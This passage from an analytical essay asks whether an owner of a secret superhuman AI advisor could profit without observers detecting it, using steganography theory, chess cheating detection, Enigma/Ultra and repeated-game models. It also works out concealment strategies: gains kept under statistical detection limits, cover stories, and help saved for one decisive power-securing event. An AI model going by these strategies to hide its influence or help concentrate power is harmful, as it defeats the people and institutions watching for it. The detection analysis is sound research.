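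Experiments with hidden messages confirm that a sender who guesses wrong about the warden's test can generally hide less data. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) studies senders who spread a message over many images. The sender uses a detection program to find the images where hidden data is least noticeable to the program, and puts most of the message there. In earlier experiments where the warden used the same program, 100 times as many images could hold about 50 times as much hidden data, well above the square-root limit, apparently because the program barely reacts to hidden data in some images. When the warden used a different program, the sender could generally hide less data, and the amount grew more slowly as images were added. The most aggressive sender, which completely fills the images that appear safest, was very sensitive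 to the difference between programs.

Dworetzky and Fridrich found that this loss occurs no matter who has the better program, so the advisor can't count on winning by being cleverer. It could have a far better test than the observer and still put its gains in places that the observer's cruder test happens to cover.

Future tests raise the same problem, since observers can keep old records and examine them again. In chess, a cheat can pass one test and fail a newer one. The advisor could anticipate some future methods, but it would also have to anticipate future data. A rival's files may become public in a lawsuit, or an investigator may combine two previously unconnected databases. A low KL divergence covers only the original record, so it doesn't protect the advisor against this new evidence.

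The people who carry out the plans are another source of error. They may misunderstand an instruction, lose their nerve or apply a good idea where the advisor never suggested it. Suppose the advisor aims for a z-score of 1 over 1,000 decisions, but early success encourages the staff to carry out each plan 0.1 standard deviations better than the advisor expected. The expected z-score rises to 4.2. The advisor can correct for this once it notices, but the earlier results stay in the record.

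The advisor may not know how well the observer knows the baseline. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (Yu, Wei and Luo, 2020) describes the equivalent problem for radio, where a sender who does not know a lower limit on the warden's noise must hide less information than the square-root limit would otherwise allow. In the owner's case, suppose the advisor assumes that the observer's estimate is off by 0.05 and takes the full gain of 5,010 standard deviations over 100,000 decisions. If the estimate is off by only 0.01, the z-score is 4.8. A cautious advisor would plan for 0.01 and accept a gain of about 1,050 standard deviations. It would also have to allow for the estimate improving later, especially if observers use AI.

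### Whether intelligence can replace the missing information

A defender of the argument could say that superhuman intelligence reduces the amount of data the advisor needs. A statistician who doesn't know how a business works might have to estimate 20 features separately, while an advisor that understands the business could derive most of them from a few facts about customers and costs, which lowers k in the formula. The advisor could also guess what a competent investigator would record and leave a margin for anything it had overlooked.

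Some gains also require no knowledge of the baseline. Suppose half of the owner's 1,000 decisions matter much more than the others, and only the owner knows which. The advisor raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% in the important decisions and lowers it to 40% in the rest. To an observer who can't tell them apart, every decision still has a 50% chance of success. The owner succeeds in about 50 more of the important decisions, and this gain grows in proportion to the total number of decisions. Similarly, users of a hiding method that Cachin describes need to know only that ordinary messages come from a series of independent experiments.

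A critic would reply that the advisor no longer needs to know the baseline, but now has to be sure that the observer will never learn which decisions were important. The advisor can't settle this by reasoning alone, because a former employee, for example, may have kept a list. An observer with that list could compare 300 successes in 500 important decisions with 200 in 500 unimportant ones, which gives a z-score of 6.3.

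The critic is right that even a superhuman advisor can't work out facts that its data don't determine. If two possible versions of the observer's files fit everything the advisor has seen equally well, the advisor can only assign probabilities to them and plan for the worse one. But the defender doesn't need the advisor to know everything, because an advisor that judges its own ignorance correctly can keep the risk of detection low by taking a smaller gain, making fewer decisions or staying out of fields with detailed records.

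The loss from this caution depends mostly on the length of the record. An imitation error of 0.01 nats per decision adds up to 0.2 nats after 20 decisions, which is very little evidence, but to 10,000 nats after a million trades.

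## A measured case: limited engine help in chess

Chess is the field where researchers have come closest to measuring what a secret advisor can do. The advisor is a chess engine, the owner is a player who consults it for a few moves, and the observers are the officials and websites that look for cheats. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who designs tests for cheating, says in the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (2022) that ordinary phone software can "destroy any human player on the planet". According to the article, a high-level player might need such advice for only a move or two to win. Observers can examine the plan (the moves) separately from the record (the results).

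### What a few good moves are worth

Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, had two copies of the engine Stockfish play each other at 1500 Elo, the level of a player a little past the beginner stage. A third copy, set to 3190 Elo and stronger than the world champion, could choose a few of White's moves. Each average score comes from a million games, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

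Elo ratings predict scores from the difference D between two players' ratings. The stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), so an average score of s corresponds to a rating advantage of

D = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)).

The rating gains below leave out the roughly 10 points that White gets from moving first.

| Help per game | Average score | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | 0 |
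| Five moves at random moments | 0.585 | 50 |
| One move, simple timing rule | 0.656 | 100 |
| One move, best timing rule | 0.705 | 140 |
| Two moves, best timing rule | 0.822 | 255 |

The simple rule uses the helper as soon as its move would improve White's position by more than a fixed amount. The best rule estimates how much a strong move now would raise the final score, and uses the helper only if waiting is unlikely to gain more. One helper move timed this way raises the score almost three times as much as five used at random times.

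If the helper chose every move, White would win practically every game. Two well-timed moves therefore give White about 63% of the possible gain, and one gives 39%. This is good evidence for the argument, because an owner can give up nearly all of the advisor's help and still keep much of its value if a few decisions matter far more than the rest and the advisor can recognize them.

The figures are probably too high for human players. Keren compared the engines with humans of the same rating on Lichess and found that the engines were better at turning an advantage into a win. From positions at move 30 with an expected score of 0.75, the engines averaged 0.81 and the humans 0.64. Allowing for this difference, Keren estimates that one well-timed move would give a human an average score of about 0.63, a gain of roughly 85 rating points. The experiments covered only one level of play, and grandmasters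 presumably make fewer large mistakes for a helper to correct.

### What the moves reveal

The standard test for cheating counts how often a player chooses the engine's favorite move. Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, gives the normal rates: players rated 1400 match Stockfish on about 39% of moves, and players rated 2800 on about 61%. The full version of the test estimates, for each position i, the probability rᵢ that a player of a given rating would find the engine's move. If the player finds M of them, the z-score is

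z = (M − Σrᵢ) / √(Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ)).

Regan treats a z-score of 2.5 as strong support for other evidence, such as a hidden phone, and one of 5 as enough to consider a judgment on statistics alone.

The formula adds up the whole record, so it ignores which of the moves were good. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, propose a test that takes their order into account. For each move they record how difficult the position was and how good the move was. Strong players without help tend to make worse moves in harder positions. Someone who turns to an engine when the game gets difficult will show the opposite pattern, with good moves just after the difficulty rises. If cₜ is the difficulty at move t and qₜ is the quality of the move, the main statistic is

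½ Σ (cₜ₋₁qₜ − cₜqₜ₋₁).

It averages about zero for unaided players and is positive when good moves tend to follow difficult positions.

One game provides little evidence, so the test keeps a running total that starts at 1. A game so unusual that only 1 in 100 unaided games would match it multiplies the total by about 4.5, and a typical game multiplies it by about 0.64. The test flags the player if the total ever reaches 100. For an unaided player, the total behaves like the money of a gambler making fair or slightly unfavorable bets, who has at most a 1% chance of ever turning $1 into $100. Observers can therefore check after every game without raising the false-alarm rate above 1%.

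Turk and Polson tried the test on simulated games in which the player makes 40 moves and an engine chooses some of the moves in the hardest positions. Over a 40-game match, the test had almost no chance of catching a player who used up to five engine moves per game. The chance was 15% with eight engine moves, 79% with 12, and 100% with 20.

They describe this as a limit on any method that uses move quality, but that claim is too broad. Their simulation gave assisted and unaided players similar overall match rates, so a simple count could detect little. In real games, a player rated about 1500 would match the engine on roughly 640 of 1,600 moves over 40 games, with a standard deviation of about 20. Five additional matches per game would add 200 and produce a z-score of about 10. One additional match per game would produce a z-score of about 2, and two would produce about 4. These are upper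 estimates, because the player would have found some of the moves anyway and the observer's engine may prefer different ones. To avoid detection by the count, the player would have to play worse than usual in other positions, which would reduce the gain.

*Chess Signatures of Play* includes an extreme example of such a player. Turk and Polson took simulated games at the level of Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, and rearranged the quality of the moves so that the best moves came in the hardest positions. This left the number of engine matches, the average error and Regan's z-score unchanged, so a test based on them could do no better than chance. The order-sensitive test flagged the rearranged player in 61% of 40-game matches and the unaided player in only 0.3%.

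The order-sensitive test also misses some kinds of engine help. The table shows the probability that each detector rated a random assisted game as more suspicious than a random unaided one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Kind of help | Count and average quality | Order of moves | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little on every move | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Rearranged to fit the hardest positions | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

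The combined detector is slightly worse than the better single test in each row, but it is the only one that works in both rows, so an observer who doesn't know how the owner uses the advisor would choose it.

All of these players are simulated, and the simulation assumes that assisted moves improve one move after the position becomes difficult. Real cheats may not follow that pattern, so the detection rates could be quite different in practice.

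### What the results reveal

An observer can use Keren's scores to test for engine help without examining the moves. Suppose a player whose true strength the observer knows plays 40 games as White against equally rated opponents. The standard deviation is at most 0.5 for a single result, and so at most 0.5/√40, or 0.079, for the average over 40 games. One well-timed engine move per game raises the expected average from 0.515 to 0.705, an increase of (0.705 − 0.515) / 0.079 = 2.4 standard deviations. With two such moves, the increase is 3.9 standard deviations. Draws raise these z-scores because they make results vary less. *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess* (Rosenthal, 2025) fitted a 12% draw rate to online games between equals, and at that rate the z-scores are about 2.6 and 4.1.

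At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this test would catch the player with one assisted move about half the time and the player with two more than 90% of the time. The order-sensitive test has almost no chance of catching either. A player's results can therefore reveal help that is undetectable from the moves. However, the comparison combines two separate simulations, and Keren's players did not play worse elsewhere to disguise their help.

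Under the square-root limit, a player who keeps the expected z-score at 1 can gain only about three extra points in 40 games, whereas taking one well-timed move in every game would gain 7.6. Over 1,000 games, the limit is 16 points, while one such move per game would gain 190. A player who takes one per game passes a z-score of 1 after seven games.

Engine help is harder to detect from results under ordinary conditions. A tournament player has White in only half the games, and if the engine helped only in those, the z-scores after 40 games would be 1.2 and 1.9. For a human who scored 0.63 with one assisted move, the z-score would be about 1.5 even with White in every game. If the observer's estimate of the player's true strength is typically off by 50 rating points, the original z-scores of 2.4 and 3.9 fall to 1.8 and 2.9.

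Rosenthal also points out that someone who cheats consistently in every game may reach a very high rating, after which their wins look normal for that rating. An owner's wins also look normal when there is no earlier record to compare them with. Observers then need a baseline from a setting where the advisor can't help. According to Rosenthal, Chess.com, the largest chess website, compares players' online performance with how they play in person and sometimes requires cameras in their homes.

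### The accusation against Nakamura

In November 2023, Hikaru Nakamura, a five-time US champion, scored 45.5 points in 46 games of three-minute chess on Chess.com. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik suggested in a blog post that Nakamura might have cheated. *Fast Algorithm for Calculating Probability of Chess Winning Streaks* (2025) quotes the post, in which Kramnik cited performances with "EXTREMELY low mathematical probability", some "way below one percent".

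Rosenthal examined all 57,421 games that Nakamura had played on Chess.com, without pay and at the request of the site's chief executive. Given the players' ratings, the expected score in the 46 games was 40.4. The actual score was roughly 2.4 standard deviations higher. One well-timed engine move per game would produce about the same excess over 40 games between equals. The probability of scoring so well in those 46 games was about 1 in 521.

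But Kramnik chose those games after seeing the results. Over ten years, 21 of Nakamura's streaks of at least 25 games had a probability below 1 in 200, and the disputed one was only the eleventh least likely. Rosenthal simulated Nakamura's whole career 10,000 times using probabilities based on the ratings. In 45% of the simulations, at least one streak was as unlikely as the rarest real one, which had a probability of 1 in 6,943. Leaving Nakamura's own games out when estimating the probabilities did not change the conclusion.

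Nakamura's moves also gave reason to doubt the accusation. In *Have I Been Cheating at Wordle?* (Regan, 2023), the z-scores for his agreement with several engines were between 0.6 and 1.7, all within the normal range. They fell to between −0.2 and 0.5 when Regan added six more games against the last opponent. Nakamura had played 50 to 75 rating points better than expected, but his opponents had played more than 200 points worse. The gap in playing strength was therefore much larger than the ratings implied, which made a long winning streak much less surprising.

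In a third analysis, *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024) estimated the probability that Nakamura was innocent given the streak. They accused Kramnik of committing the prosecutor's fallacy by confusing that probability with the probability of the streak if Nakamura was innocent. They put the probability of the streak without cheating at 0.0286 and assumed that a cheater would certainly achieve it. If one player in 10,000 cheats, the odds of innocence are 10,000 × 0.0286, or 286 to 1, a probability of more than 99.6%. If one in 500 cheats, the probability of innocence is 93.5%.

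The exact percentage deserves little weight. Rosenthal's probability of 1 in 521 is about 15 times smaller than the one behind the 99.6%, and using it in the same formula would reduce the result to 95%. Both calculations use only a streak that the accuser picked out. Nakamura objected to that selection, and Maharaj and colleagues called his objection a violation of the likelihood principle, under which the rule for when to stop collecting data should not affect the conclusion. But Nakamura was objecting that the accuser had left out thousands of other games, not that data collection had stopped at a convenient moment. The full record is better evidence, and it contains nothing surprising.

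Even when nobody has picked the games, the chance that a player with a high score cheated depends on how common cheating is. A z-score of 4 or more occurs by chance about once in 31,574 times, according to *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*. Regan estimates that between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 players cheat in person, and about one in 50 online. If one in 10,000 cheats and every cheat reaches a z-score of 4, a player who reaches it is only about three times as likely to be a cheat as not. If one in 50 cheats, the odds that such a player is a cheat rise to more than 600 to 1. An observer who thinks secret advisors are very rare therefore needs stronger evidence before acting.

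False accusations can also harm the accuser. In July 2026, FIDE, the international chess federation, announced a two-year ban on Kramnik, with the second year suspended, for publicly accusing players including the grandmasters David Navara and Daniel Naroditsky. The ruling did not name Nakamura or determine whether Kramnik's statistical method was valid. Kramnik appealed a week later, according to *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ* (Алешин, 2026).

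### How an owner's position differs

People trying to detect cheating in chess have advantages that few observers in other fields have. Their engines are as strong as the cheat's, so they can grade every move, whereas an observer of business plans would need comparable AI to do the same. They also have ratings based on many earlier games, fixed rules, and a steady supply of new results. Even so, a player who received one well-timed engine move per game would have to play about 170 games as White before the expected z-score from results alone reached 5. A business owner who made ten major decisions a year, with the same proportional benefit from advice on each, would take 17 years to leave that much evidence.

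An advantage in chess also disappears when the next game starts from an equal position. A company can invest the profit from one good decision, so a few early pieces of advice could be worth more to it than to a chess player.

On the other hand, choosing the right moment is easier in chess, because the helper sees the whole board and can evaluate every position. Even so, its timing is imperfect. When Keren let it compare two moments and keep the better final result, the average score with one move rose from 0.705 to 0.743. An advisor on mergers or elections has to judge which decisions are critical from incomplete information. If it often chooses the wrong ones, its owner's gain will be closer to the gain from the random moves, where five moves raised the score by only 0.07.

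## When a hidden advantage is worth using

Each time the owner uses the advisor, they gain something but leave some evidence, which may make later gains harder to get. How much the evidence hurts the owner depends partly on what rivals already suspected.

### How suspicion changes the evidence

Suppose an owner's record is 20 times as likely with an advisor as without one. By Bayes' rule, an observer multiplies their prior odds that the owner has an advisor by 20. An observer who started at 1% had odds of 1 to 99, which become 20 to 99, or about 17%. One who started at 30% had odds of 3 to 7, which become 60 to 7, or about 90%. The same record might lead the first observer to make a few inquiries and the second to act.

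The table shows the record of 1,000 decisions that has an even chance of convincing an observer who acts at 90% certainty.

| Initial probability of an advisor | Likelihood ratio needed | Evidence (nats) | Expected z-score | Owner's total gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90,000 | 11.4 | 4.8 | 151 |
| 1% | 891 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 117 |
| 30% | 21 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 78 |

Suspicion therefore reduces the owner's gain less than one might expect. The owner can still gain about half as much against an observer whose initial suspicion is 30% as against one whose initial suspicion is 1 in 10,000, because the evidence needed depends on the logarithm of the odds and the gain depends only on the square root of that evidence.

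Observers may also consider more than two explanations. Suppose an observer starts with a 1% probability of a secret advisor, 30% for some other hidden cause, such as inside information or a brilliant new employee, and 69% for luck. If the record is 20 times as likely under either hidden cause as under luck, the probability of an advisor rises only to about 3%, while that of another hidden cause rises to 87%. The observer now believes the record has a hidden cause but still doubts that it is an advisor. The owner still isn't safe, because an insider trading investigation may search the same computers and emails as a search for secret AI.

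### The inquiries that cleared Enigma

The best-known case of a hidden advantage surviving repeated suspicion is Ultra, the intelligence the Allies gained in the Second World War by reading thousands of German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. German intelligence bureaus investigated the machine's security many times. According to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, they kept concluding that it was secure and blamed leaks on every other possible source, even their own radio operators. When Ultra helped the British sink the battleship *Bismarck*, the Germans blamed loose talk and secret agents, according to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security*. When convoys steered around waiting U-boats, the Germans credited radar and other British detection devices.

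The investigators started with a very low prior probability that anyone could break Enigma, whose makers advertised 15 million million possible substitutions for each letter. They also had good alternative explanations, some of them partly true. British aircraft had a new radar that let them surprise U-boats on the surface, and the Germans had recovered a set from a bomber shot down at Rotterdam. The Allies supplied other explanations. Ratcliff describes a rule that commanders could act on Ultra only if a second source, such as a prisoner's interrogation, could serve as a cover story. This rule resembles the plausibility constraint, since every action had to be one that an army without Ultra could have taken.

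By 1970, the Allies had kept quiet about breaking Enigma for 25 years. Captain Heinz Bonatz, a former head of German naval signals intelligence, still defended Enigma that year, arguing in part that the Allies would never have kept such a triumph quiet.

*Der Fall WICHER*, an internal history by Meyer that the US National Security Agency declassified in 2007, suggests that the Germans were more aware of enemy codebreaking than they might appear. It reports that in 1939 they found decrypted German messages showing that Polish codebreakers had been reading Enigma before the war. In August 1943, a German spy in the US Navy Department reported that the Allies were reading orders to U-boats. That same month, the German navy noticed that Allied forces had turned up at each of a series of secret meetings at sea. The navy eventually conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat ciphers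 for a short time in 1943, but concluded that they could have done so only with captured, stolen or betrayed keys.

The German services also didn't share their evidence. The navy apparently knew nothing about the Polish decrypts, and the armed forces high command didn't know about the spy's report. Either organization might have reached a different conclusion if it had seen the other's files.

The Germans wrongly blamed traitors and captured keys, but Meyer says their precautions still made the Allied codebreakers' work much harder. The Germans spread their messages over more keys, changed procedures and sent important orders by cable or courier. Similarly, a company that wrongly suspects a spy might restrict access to its plans and so deprive a competitor's advisor of useful data.

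Enigma shows that a large advantage can stay hidden for years under investigation, but it is only one case, and people know about it partly because the secret lasted. Meyer thinks a few more interrogations might have exposed it.

### Whether today's rivals would be as slow

Some of the German investigators' reasons for doubt would not apply to an owner's rivals. In 1940, German analysts thought that reading Enigma would take either a special deciphering machine or a long run on punch-card equipment, and they doubted that the Poles had managed it. Rivals today know that powerful AI exists, and Mills has reported that leading companies hold models they have not released. Rivals would therefore probably consider a hidden advantage much more likely from the start than the Germans did.

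Most of them would also have less pride at stake. Wilhelm Fenner, who assessed the Polish evidence for the armed forces high command, had helped develop Enigma's plugboard. According to Meyer, senior German cryptographers may have been reluctant to believe that young Polish mathematicians had done what they could not. A regulator has no such reason to dismiss an advisor, but an AI company that considers itself the leader might have one.

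Unlike the Allies, however, the owner can credit public AI for an unusually good record. Suppose the record has a z-score of 3 compared with people who use no AI, which is 4.5 nats of evidence on average. If skillful use of public models would produce a z-score of 2 by itself, the record is only one standard deviation better than public AI would explain, and the evidence for a secret advisor falls to 0.5 nats. The plausibility constraint also loosens, because a plan only has to be one that a capable human with public AI could have produced.

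This explanation covers only gains that public AI could deliver, and it becomes less useful as competitors adopt the same models and improve their own results. Rivals would probably suspect AI much sooner than the Germans suspected a broken cipher, but they would find it harder to tell a secret advisor from ordinary AI.

### When the observer has a fixed limit

In *Strategically Acting on Information*, Wang (2024) calculates how to use secret information against an observer who tolerates limited suspicion. In each round, the player can choose to succeed or fail, and every success is worth the same. The observer thinks the player is guessing, estimates the success rate after each round, and ends the game for good if the estimate exceeds a fixed limit.

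Suppose the limit is 25% and the observer starts as if they had already seen one success in nine attempts. One success raises their estimate to 2 in 10, or 20%. A second in a row would raise it to 3 in 11, or 27%, and end the game. The best strategy depends on the player's discount factor, which is how much a success in the next round is worth compared with one now.

- Below 0.62, the player takes two successes at once and accepts that the game is over.
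- Between 0.62 and 0.82, the player succeeds, fails once on purpose, then takes two more successes, the second of which ends the game.
- Above 0.82, the player never exceeds the limit, and eventually fails on purpose three times for every success.

The middle case surprised even Wang, because the player gives something up to gain a little extra trust and then uses that trust up. The patient player's gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds, since this observer will accept a 25% success rate forever. The discount factor can also include the risk of losing the secret for unrelated reasons. A player who expects more than an 18% chance of such a loss in each round does better by taking the successes early, even if future gains would otherwise be worth as much as present ones.

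The result depends on a very simple observer. As Wang acknowledges, anyone looking at the record would probably notice a regular pattern of several failures followed by a success, which doesn't look like guessing. This observer also doesn't consider what an informed player would do.

### A rival who knows that the owner may be informed

In the 1960s, the mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied a more sophisticated rival in reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They wanted a theory of repeated disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which each side's actions could reveal what it knew, according to *On Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information and Asymptotically Bounded Values* (Sandomirskiy, 2015).

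In Aumann and Maschler's model, two players repeat the same game, and whatever one gains the other loses. Chance selects one of two states at the start. One player, the owner, knows which state was selected. The rival knows only the probabilities and that the owner is informed. Each sees the other's moves, but the rival doesn't see the payoffs. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) uses three of Aumann and Maschler's examples. In the first, the owner chooses top or bottom, the rival chooses left or right, and the owner wins the following amounts.

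| Owner's move | State A, rival plays left | State A, rival plays right | State B, rival plays left | State B, rival plays right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a hypothetical game, only one of two fields has oil, the northern one in state A and the southern one in state B. Each round, the owner bids for one field and the rival blocks one. The owner wins only by bidding for the field with oil while the rival blocks the empty one.

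Suppose the two states are equally likely. An owner who fully uses the information plays top in state A and bottom in state B. In the first round the rival can only guess, so the owner wins ½ on average. But the owner's move reveals the state, so the rival blocks the correct field in every later round and the owner wins nothing more.

If the owner instead ignores the information and chooses at random, the owner wins ¼ per round on average and the rival learns nothing. After three rounds this owner is ahead of one who uses the information fully, and after 100 rounds has won 25 instead of ½. Using the information fully is better only if the owner values each round less than half as much as the one before.

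The owner could also use the information slightly, by choosing the correct field with probability ½ + ε instead of ½. That adds ε/2 to the first round's winnings. But the rival then raises its probability that the chosen field is the correct one from ½ to ½ + ε, so the owner can win only ¼ − ε² in each later round. With 100 rounds still to play, the best ε is 1/400, and the net gain is about 0.0006. As in the square-root limit, the first-round gain is proportional to ε and the later loss is proportional to ε².

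If we reverse the signs, so that the owner loses 1 wherever the first game paid 1, the owner does best by using the information fully. An owner who ignores it loses ¼ per round, but one who uses it can play bottom in state A and top in state B and never lose anything. The rival soon works out the state but can't use that knowledge to make the owner lose. An advisor that tells its owner which investment will fail may provide this kind of information, because the owner can openly avoid that investment year after year.

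In the third example, the best policy is to reveal part of the information. In state A the owner wins 1 at top-left and 2 at bottom-right. In state B the owner loses 2 at top-left and 1 at bottom-right. All other payoffs are zero. If the states are equally likely, the owner averages zero per round by revealing either everything or nothing. If the owner instead reveals state A in half the games where it occurs, and gives no sign in all other games, state A is revealed in a quarter of all games. The owner wins an average of ⅔ per round in those. In the rest, the rival's probability for state A falls to ⅓ and the owner breaks even. The overall average is ¼ × ⅔ = ⅙ per round.

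Aumann and Maschler's "Cav u" theorem covers all three examples. Let p be the rival's probability for state A, and let u(p) be what the owner can win per round while ignoring the information. If the graph of u dips, the owner can partly reveal the state at the start, so that the rival's belief moves at random to one side of the dip or the other. The owner then averages the payoffs at those two points, which lie on a straight line above the dip. Cav u, short for the concavification of u, is the graph after straight lines have bridged every dip of this kind. Over N rounds the owner can win

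N × Cav u(p) + an extra gain of at most order √N.

In the first game, u(p) = p(1 − p) has no dip, so the owner does best by revealing almost nothing. In the second, u(p) = −p(1 − p) is one large dip, so the owner reveals everything.

The extra gain comes from continuing to use the information after the start. In each round, this gain is at most proportional to how far the owner's move shifts the rival's belief. The squares of these shifts add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p), or ¼ when the states are equally likely, because the belief cannot move past certainty. Over N rounds, the shifts can therefore total at most √(N × ¼), or ½√N, on average.

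Even that may be optimistic. Sandomirskiy describes a model of insider trading in which two traders repeatedly bid for a share worth either 0 or 1, and the higher bidder buys it from the other. Only the insider knows the share's value. If the traders can name any price, the insider's total profit over N rounds grows as √N. If prices must be multiples of some smallest unit, the profit stops growing however long they trade, because the insider can no longer change the price by a tiny amount and each larger change reveals too much about the share's value. Similarly, an owner who can act on advice only through conspicuous moves might gain little more in a thousand decisions than in ten.

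The theorem is less discouraging for an owner whose advisor keeps supplying new information. In the oil example, if chance selected the state again before every round, the owner could use the information fully and win ½ each time, because the rival could learn nothing about the new state from old moves. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues analyze the cases in between, where the state changes occasionally, and find that the best strategy alternates between periods of hiding the information and revealing it. An advisor that solves a different problem each month is close to the case where the state is selected again every round. However, the owner has the advisor every month, and a rival who infers this can refuse to trade with the owner at all.

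The theorem also assumes an owner who cares about the long run. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) extends part of it to any payoff that depends only on long-run behavior, such as whether breakthroughs in a research program occur often enough. For such payoffs, the owner can guarantee the amount given by Cav u and has to reveal information only once, at the start. The result doesn't cover an owner who values early gains more than late ones.

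### Waiting for higher stakes

So far, every round has had the same stakes. Wang cites a 2023 study by Lee of a two-round game in which the stakes differ. The informed player uses the information immediately if the first round is worth a lot, but if it is worth little, the player pretends to know nothing and waits for the second round.

Decades earlier, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) treated the general problem in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*. He observes that cracked codes, spies, double agents and new weapons all present the same choice of when to use them, since using any of them may reveal it. He draws on J. C. Masterman's history of the German spies whom British intelligence turned into double agents during the Second World War. Such an agent had to send Berlin a good deal of true information to be believed, and a single important lie could then end the agent's usefulness.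 But if the British waited too long to tell that lie, the Germans might discover the agent first.

Axelrod uses as an illustration a dice game in which waiting costs money and higher rolls pay more. On average, a player who accepts the first roll wins $7, one who waits for a three or better wins $8.25, and one who holds out for a six loses $3.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, applied the model to secret ways of breaking into computers. They describe such a resource by two probabilities. Its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if its holder uses it now. Its persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work if the holder doesn't. The holder sees the current stakes, knows only how often different stakes occur in the future, and uses the resource whenever the stakes reach a threshold T. If q is the chance of that in any period, G is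 the average gain from each use, and w is the discount factor, the resource is worth

V = qG / (1 − wP + qw(P − S)).

Suppose each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, with w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4. With a threshold of 3, the holder acts in two years out of three and gains 4.5 on average, so

V = 3 / (0.28 + 0.24) ≈ 5.77.

That is the best threshold. Acting every year gives 5.47, and waiting for a 6 gives 2.94. If stealth were also 0.8, using the advantage would add no risk, and the holder should act every year. Rare large stakes justify more patience. If the stakes were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead, the best threshold would be 8, the fourth level rather than the third.

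Axelrod and Iliev cite China's halt of rare earth exports in 2010 as an example of poor timing. China controlled 97% of the world's exports of these metals, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars, and abruptly stopped exporting them during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained. Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the threat as effectively again. The resource had high persistence and very low stealth, and by their model China should have saved it for something more important.

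The model leaves out an owner's option to take small gains on routine decisions with high stealth and save the best advice for a major one. The option exists because an advisor can vary how much it helps, whereas a way of breaking into a computer either works or doesn't. But every routine gain uses up some of the detection budget and may leave rivals more suspicious when the major decision arrives.

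The advisor's persistence depends heavily on how soon rivals build something comparable. Axelrod and Iliev show that when others are more likely to discover the same resource, its holder should accept lower stakes and use it sooner. Waiting is also riskier when important decisions are rare. With the same yearly risk of losing the secret, an owner who makes one important decision a year is more likely to lose it before the next one than an owner who makes a hundred.

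Real decisions of this kind are hard to reconstruct. According to one popular account, Britain let German bombers devastate Coventry in 1940 rather than risk exposing Ultra by protecting the city. Axelrod notes that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn dispute this.

### One decision that carries most of the stakes

The square-root limit constrains an owner much less when one decision matters far more than any other. Suppose 999 routine decisions are worth 1 each and one is worth 1,000. By the earlier formula for unequal decisions, the hidden gain at z = 1 is √(999 + 1,000²), or about 1,000 standard deviations of a routine result. Without secrecy, the advisor could improve every decision by one standard deviation, for a total gain of 1,999. The owner therefore loses about half of the possible gain by keeping the help hidden, compared with 97% when all 1,000 decisions are worth the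 same.

Many decisive events, such as an election or a takeover battle, end in a win or a loss, and a win that was fairly likely anyway is weak evidence of an advisor, as with Alice's election. If the advisor raises the owner's chance of winning from 30% to 95%, a win multiplies the odds that the owner has an advisor by only about 3.2. An observer who thought the probability of an advisor was 1% would raise it to about 3%, and one who started at 30% would raise it to about 58%. Neither can be confident that there is an advisor, but the second may well investigate.

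Whether that investigation matters depends on what the owner has won. If the win makes the owner dominant, rivals may be unable to act on what they find, so the secret only has to last until then. A corporate takeover is less final, and competitors and courts can examine it for years. The high stakes give them a reason to investigate how it was planned as well as the result.

The owner must therefore have a realistic chance of winning without the advisor, which favors people who already have power, such as a leading candidate or the head of a large company. An outsider would first have to acquire the money, allies and authority to take part. If that required three earlier successes, each with a 10% chance, using the advisor to secure all three could make the outsider up to 1,000 times as likely to reach the decisive event.

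The owner also needs good reason to trust the advisor, because with a single decision there is no chance to learn from a failure. The owner can do much of the testing without leaving evidence in the record, by asking for forecasts, not acting on them, and checking later whether they were right. But this doesn't test whether the owner's staff can carry out a complicated plan under pressure, and practicing on real decisions uses up the detection budget.

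Finally, the opportunity has to come while the advisor is still secret and better than what rivals have. If there is a 5% chance each year of a decisive event, and the unused advantage has an 80% chance of surviving from one year to the next, the owner has only about a 21% chance of ever using it. If the advantage's chance of surviving each year is 95%, the owner's chance rises to about 51%. An owner who helps to bring the event about can improve these odds, but rivals may notice the preparations in time to respond.

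Observers can't distinguish an owner who is waiting from one with no advisor by looking at years of ordinary results. Axelrod and Iliev warn potential targets not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low. An observer could learn more from a change in the owner's position, such as a sudden effort to raise money or gain control of a key institution, than from another decade of routine decisions.

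## Whether rivals' own AI would close the gap

In most of the calculations so far, the owner has an advisor and the observer has, at best, a good statistician. An observer who also has a capable AI can use it to make better decisions, to predict what the owner would normally achieve, and to examine the owner's old plans. The AI can be useful even if it is weaker than the advisor, but it helps less the further behind it is.

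### Rivals with good advice of their own

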